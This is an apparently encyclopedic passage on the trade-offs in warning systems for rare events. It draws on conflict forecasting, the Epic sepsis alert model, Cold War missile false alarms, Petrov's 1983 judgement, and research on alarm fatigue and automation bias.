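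The rule gives no single answer when people disagree about the costs. If a finance ministry thinks prevention averts losses of 20 times its cost, its threshold is 5%. If the foreign ministry thinks the ratio is 1,000, its threshold is 0.1%. At a forecast of 1%, the foreign ministry would act and the finance ministry would not, and better calibration cannot settle their disagreement. Nikolopoulos suggests inferring an institution's trade-off from its past policies, its capacity or explicit estimates of losses. For example, an agency that has always acted at 5% has behaved as if the averted loss were 20 times the cost, though this may reflect habit more than judgement.

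The rule also fails if someone treats the loss as infinite, because the threshold is then zero and any risk at all justifies any action that might reduce it. An agency that can afford only five missions also cannot act on 30 warnings, even if all 30 countries are above its threshold.

### Why most warnings of rare events are false

Ulfelder imagined a world of 150 countries in which five civil wars begin each year. A model sorts the countries into high and low risk, with a threshold that makes it right for 80% of the countries where a war begins and 80% of the rest. Ulfelder considered this about as good as the best forecasts of political instability at the time. The table compares that model with an imagined one that is right 95% of the time, and with a test that has a recall of 99% and a false positive rate of 1% for an event that happens in one case in 1,000.

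| | 80% right | 95% right | 99% right, rarer event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 150 | 150 | 100,000 |
| Events | 5 | 5 | 100 |
| Hits | 4 | about 5 | 99 |
| Misses | 1 | fewer than 1 | 1 |
| False alarms | 29 | about 7 | 999 |
| Share of warnings that are right | 12% | about 40% | 9% |

The model that is right 80% of the time flags 33 countries, and wars begin in only four of them. Ulfelder did not expect to see the 95% model in his lifetime, and most of its warnings would still be false. The test in the last column is far more accurate than either model, but its precision is even lower because the event it tests for is so rare.

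A better model can reduce both false alarms and misses, as the 95% column shows. Ulfelder quoted the statistician Kaiser Fung, who wrote that "it is impossible to simultaneously reduce both", but this applies to moving the threshold of a given model. The ratio of false alarms to misses stays the same as models improve, provided each is right equally often for events and non-events. It equals the ratio of non-events to events, which is 29 to 1 in both of Ulfelder's examples.

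Including costs can reverse the comparison. The next table uses the 80% model and gives all amounts as multiples of the cost of one preventive action. It assumes that each action in a country heading for war averts the loss in the first column. Totals are the cost of all actions plus the losses not averted.

| Loss averted by a well-aimed action | Never act | Act on the 33 warnings | Act in all 150 countries |
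|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 38 | 150 |
| 20 | 100 | 53 | 150 |
| 100 | 500 | 133 | 150 |
| 1,000 | 5,000 | 1,033 | 150 |

If acting costs 1 unit and the averted loss is 100, the 29 false alarms waste 29 units, while the single miss forgoes a net saving of 99, so misses cost more even though false alarms are more numerous. If the averted loss is 5, acting isn't worth the cost, even in the flagged countries. If it is 1,000, acting everywhere is best, because even the 117 unflagged countries have an average risk of nearly 1%. The model's warnings are worth following only if the averted loss is between about 8 and 117 times the cost of acting.

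Ulfelder thought mass killing was worth acting on because money cannot repair the harm. He also acknowledged that decision-makers would find a list of 33 countries frustrating, because they would have to spread limited resources thinly.

### Sepsis alerts: many misses and many false alarms

Hospitals have tested warnings on far more events than any conflict forecaster can. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a medical-records software company, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

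Researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019 and published the results in 2021. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays (7%). The model caught 843 of these cases and missed 1,709 (67%). It raised alerts in 6,971 stays, and about 6,100 of those were false alarms. Both errors were common because the model was poor at distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without it (AUC 0.63).

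The practical benefit was smaller than the number of hits suggests. Only 183 of the patients the model caught had not received timely antibiotics, so it flagged about 38 patients for each one whose treatment it might have sped up. One reason may be that much of its apparent skill came from signs that doctors already suspected sepsis. When limited to data recorded before doctors ordered tests or treatment, the model did no better than a coin toss, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). Results also varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 for the model's first version.

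Epic released a second version in 2022, which uses boosted trees and lets each hospital adjust the model to its own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, setting each threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 198,494 visits to Mass General Brigham hospitals, using a threshold that balanced misses against false alarms. The table gives approximate counts, calculated from the published rates. The 2021 evaluation defined sepsis differently, so its row is not strictly comparable.

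| Version and place | Sepsis cases | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, Michigan | 2,552 | 843 | 1,709 | 6,100 | 12% |
| Second, Michigan | 1,345 | 810 | 540 | 5,300 | 13% |
| Second, Oregon | 2,326 | 1,400 | 930 | 4,000 | 26% |
| Second, Mass General Brigham | 5,832 | 4,800 | 1,000 | 37,000 | 11% |

The second version is clearly better. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across the four systems that Wong and colleagues studied, and from 0.80 to 0.90 when they counted only predictions made before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis. But false alarms outnumbered misses in all four systems, by about 4 to 1 in Oregon and 36 to 1 at Mass General Brigham, where the lower threshold caught more cases.

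Whether these false alarms are too many depends on what staff must do after each alert. At Mass General Brigham, staff would have to assess about nine patients to find one with sepsis. That may be worthwhile if the assessment is a short visit from a nurse, since Dutta and colleagues cite research linking each hour's delay in treatment to 4% more deaths. The burden is heavier when repeat alerts for the same patient are counted separately. Wong and colleagues found that staff would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours reduced the total but did not make the remaining alerts more accurate.

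To catch 60% of cases, the alert score had to be 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a single national threshold would not have worked. The official recall also leaves out patients who developed sepsis in the first hour. Wong and colleagues excluded them because the model gives no reliable score that early without a blood count. These patients were 30% of all sepsis cases in Michigan, so catching 60% of the rest means catching about 42% of the total.

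The share of false alarms also depends on how the event is defined. Dutta and colleagues tried three standard definitions of sepsis. The model ranked patients best under the narrowest one, with an AUC of 0.94, but only 1.2% of visits met that definition, and only 7% of warnings were right.

### Missile warnings: every alarm so far has been false

No country has ever launched a nuclear missile attack on the United States or Russia, so their warning systems have had a precision of zero. Nobody can measure their recall, which is the most important number. Even a system that could not detect an attack would have no recorded misses.

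After a series of false alerts, US senators Hart and Goldwater investigated the American missile warning system. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), describes how satellites look for the heat of missile engines and radars then track the missiles. Other things give off similar heat, so the system has to be sensitive enough to miss no launch without overwhelming its operators. The senators called this balance a continuing problem. Officers handled doubtful signals in stages, each involving more senior people.

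| Stage | Number, January 1979 to June 1980 |
|---|---|
| Routine conferences on signals and sensor changes | 3,703 |
| Conferences on a possible threat to North America | 147 |
| Threat assessment conferences, with senior commanders | 4 |
| Missile attack conferences, with the president | 0 |

A possible threat came up about twice a week. If the true risk of an attack was 1% a year and the system was certain to detect one, only about one in 10,000 of these possible threats would be real. About one in 270 threat assessment conferences would concern a real attack. Each stage discards most of the false alarms, so alarms that reach a later stage deserve more attention, but even those would almost always be false.

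The first of the four threat assessments came on 3 October 1979, when a radar mistook a rocket body falling out of orbit for a submarine-launched missile. Colonel William Odom, a White House aide, took the call at four in the morning and described the experience as "chilling", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). Another came in March 1980, when one of four missiles launched in a Soviet training exercise seemed to be on a threatening course. The other two alarms came from computers.

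On 9 November 1979, screens at the main command posts showed a massive Soviet strike. According to Forden's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, at least ten fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command plane, without the president on board. Within minutes, officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no sign of an attack. The usual explanation is that someone loaded a training tape by mistake. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) disputes this and attributes the false alarm to test software that somehow passed a simulated attack to the live displays. The commander later admitted that engineers could not reproduce the failure exactly.

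On 3 June 1980, a faulty chip began putting the digit 2 in messages that should have reported zero missiles. Bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines. Officers soon concluded that the data were wrong, because the sensors showed nothing, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and different command posts saw different attacks. The fault recurred three days later, while engineers were trying to reproduce it, and the crews started their engines again.

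These responses fit the cost rule quite well. Bombers on the ground could be destroyed within minutes, while starting their engines does little harm and is easy to reverse, so the threshold for doing it should be very low. A 1980 Pentagon memo published by the National Security Archive argues that the bombers' alert status must rise on any missile warning, however unlikely. Hardly any probability short of certainty could justify launching nuclear missiles, because a launch would not stop missiles already on their way and, after a false alarm, would start the war that the system exists to prevent.

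False alarms can also change the threshold for acting on a warning. Before June 1980, the duty officer at the bombers' headquarters had orders to alert the crews on any sign of attack. Afterwards, in most conditions, the officer had to compare the computer's message with data straight from the sensors. That should prevent some false alarms, but it takes time, which would be scarce in a real attack.

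Hart and Goldwater concluded that the June alerts had not brought the country close to nuclear war, because people had correctly judged the faulty data. But they asked whether the same officers could have handled a real attack that began during the confusion. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his work, the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that the alarms could have been more dangerous had they coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis. Four alarms that officers dismissed in relatively calm times are little evidence of how officers would judge one in a confrontation.

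### The Soviet alarm of 1983

In the American computer failures, the sensors worked and showed nothing, but on 26 September 1983 the sensor itself was wrong. Sunlight reflected from high clouds caused a new Soviet satellite system to report a missile launch from the United States, followed by four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge, judged it a false alarm, reasoning that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. He also distrusted the satellites, and ground radar showed nothing unusual, as Physics Today notes.

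Petrov's reasoning can be put in terms of odds. Suppose one attack in 100 would begin with so few missiles, while half of all satellite faults would produce a handful of false launches. Seeing five missiles then makes the odds of a real attack 50 times lower. This works only if attacks rarely begin with so few missiles, and it would have led Petrov to dismiss a small attack. Forden suggests the outcome might have been different if the reflections had looked like hundreds of missiles.

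### VRYAN: a computer model of a first strike

Besides Petrov's missile-warning satellites, the Soviet Union had a computer model, VRYAN, meant to estimate the danger of war. The National Interest's *In 1983, America and Russia Almost Slipped Into a Nuclear War* dates the model to 1979, and Business Insider's *In the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union had a computer program* says it used more than 40,000 weighted elements. A special KGB unit ran it to compare Soviet and American strength. *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret review by the U.S. President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, explains that the model was meant to warn when the Soviet Union had become so much weaker than the United States that striking first might be justified.

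No nuclear first strike had ever occurred, so nobody could have fitted those weights to past cases or checked the model's threshold. A false alarm might also have started a nuclear war, whereas in most warning systems it wastes effort.

The intelligence that Moscow collected in the same years was biased towards alarm. In 1981 the KGB launched Operation RYaN, in which its officers abroad looked for signs of a Western attack. Soviet documents published by the National Security Archive (2018) support the account of the operation by Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who spied for Britain. Jones explains in *Forecasting Nuclear War* that officers had to report alarming information even when they doubted it, and that Gordievsky called the result a "vicious circle". Moscow's requests for signs of war produced alarming reports, which gave it more reason to worry. When forecasters choose their evidence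 this way, more data can make the forecasts worse.

The war scare that produced a false alarm in Moscow may also have produced a miss in Washington. In 1984 American analysts told the president that Soviet leaders did not perceive a genuine danger of imminent conflict. The Board concluded that this understated the risk and that key Soviet leaders probably did fear a sudden attack, though it acknowledged that some of its evidence had become available only later.

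The Board blamed the miss partly on the demand for a single strong conclusion. It argued that analysts under that pressure tend to underrate change, because the safest prediction is that tomorrow will be like today. It recommended giving each possible explanation two weights, one for its probability and one for the danger of wrongly rejecting it, which is equivalent to the cost rule. Analysts in 1984 could reasonably have thought that the Soviet fear was probably propaganda and still have advised caution in case it was real.

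That danger was greatest in November 1983, during a NATO exercise called Able Archer that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union put air forces in East Germany and Poland on heightened alert, and the American officers in charge did not respond in kind. The Board thought they made the right choice but had acted on instinct, since nobody had told them what the Soviet alert might mean.

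### How people respond to false alarms

A warning system's performance also depends on the people who use it. Forden reports that many officers took the alarm of June 1980 less seriously than the one seven months earlier. The numbers on their screens were erratic, which gave them good reason to doubt the alarm, so lost trust in the system may not be the explanation. But Marshall Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, had already written that he was disturbed by "complacency" about false alerts.

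An enemy can create such complacency on purpose. From the late 1960s, Egypt held yearly exercises near the Suez Canal, and Israeli analysts came to expect a build-up of troops every autumn. In October 1973 the exercise hid preparations for an invasion. Two days before the attack, Egypt also announced the release of 20,000 reservists, according to *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* (Copple, 2024). Israel had planned to call up its reserves at least 48 hours before a war, but began only on the morning of the invasion.

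Habit was part of the problem, but Israeli intelligence was also watching for the wrong preparations. It expected a bombing campaign because of Egyptian military doctrine, but Egypt had decided to open with a ground attack. A checklist of warning signs can miss a war that begins in a new way, just as a model fitted to the last crisis can miss a different kind of crisis.

Copple concludes that military planners should act on ambiguous warnings instead of waiting for certain ones, which in effect means lowering the threshold. The argument rests mainly on the attacks of 1973 and on Pearl Harbor, where an officer dismissed a radar sighting of the Japanese aircraft as American bombers. Choosing cases in which an attack occurred runs into the forecaster's dilemma. A fair test would also count the ambiguous signs that were not followed by an attack and the cost of mobilising for each.

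Tornado warnings offer many more cases, but the evidence on false alarms is mixed. In 2009 the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States where a larger share of recent warnings had been false. In 2019 Lim, Liu and Egnoto surveyed more than 4,000 people in the American southeast. The local share of false warnings did not predict whether people said they would take shelter, and residents had little idea what that share was. The first study measured casualties, while the second relied on what people said they would do. Together they suggest that false alarms can do harm, but not that they always lead people to ignore warnings.

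Rarity can cause people to miss targets even when they are trying hard. In 2005 Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images. When half of the images contained a tool, the volunteers missed 7% of the tools. When only 1% did, they missed 30%. If a person checking a model's alarms also wrongly dismissed 30% of the real events, recall would fall from 99% for the model alone to 69% for the whole system. Trained staff may do better, but a human check that removes false alarms will usually remove some hits too.

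People can also trust a machine too much. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave some participants in a simulated flight task a computer aid that was usually but not always right. When the aid failed to flag an event, these participants missed it more often than people working without the aid did. They also sometimes followed the aid's wrong advice even when reliable instruments contradicted it. The officers of 1979 and 1980 avoided this error because they checked the sensors separately, which users who see only the model's output cannot do.

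The two dangers need different remedies. Users who have seen hundreds of false alarms need help noticing the real one, while users whose system is nearly always right need a reason to keep checking. With a lower threshold, the model misses fewer events but produces more false alarms, which people learn to ignore. Whoever sets the threshold should therefore count any harm that false alarms do to the response to later warnings, although this harm is hard to measure.

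### When a heeded warning looks false

Successful prevention can make correct warnings look like false alarms. Suppose governments act on all 33 warnings in Ulfelder's example and prevent the four wars that would have begun in those countries. An evaluator would count 33 false alarms, no hits and one miss.

Forecasters can abuse the prevention argument because nobody observes the wars that did not happen, but the forecasts limit how many prevented wars they can plausibly claim. An agency that claimed to have prevented wars in 20 of the 29 false alarms would be claiming that 24 of the 33 flagged countries had been heading for war, when the model's forecasts implied only about four. Prevention can explain why a few expected wars did not occur, but most false alarms are to be expected when the event is rare.

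In medicine, a warning can also affect whether it is counted as correct. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered both a laboratory culture and antibiotics, among other criteria. An alert may prompt a doctor to order them, and the case may then count as a hit. Sepsis rates did not change significantly after the second version went live, which suggests that the effect was small. Patients with sepsis whom nobody treated would not appear in the data.

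The cleanest way to avoid both distortions is to run a model without showing anyone its warnings. Dutta and colleagues did this, so no alert could affect patients' care. Wong and colleagues could not, because the hospitals they studied already relied on sepsis alerts.
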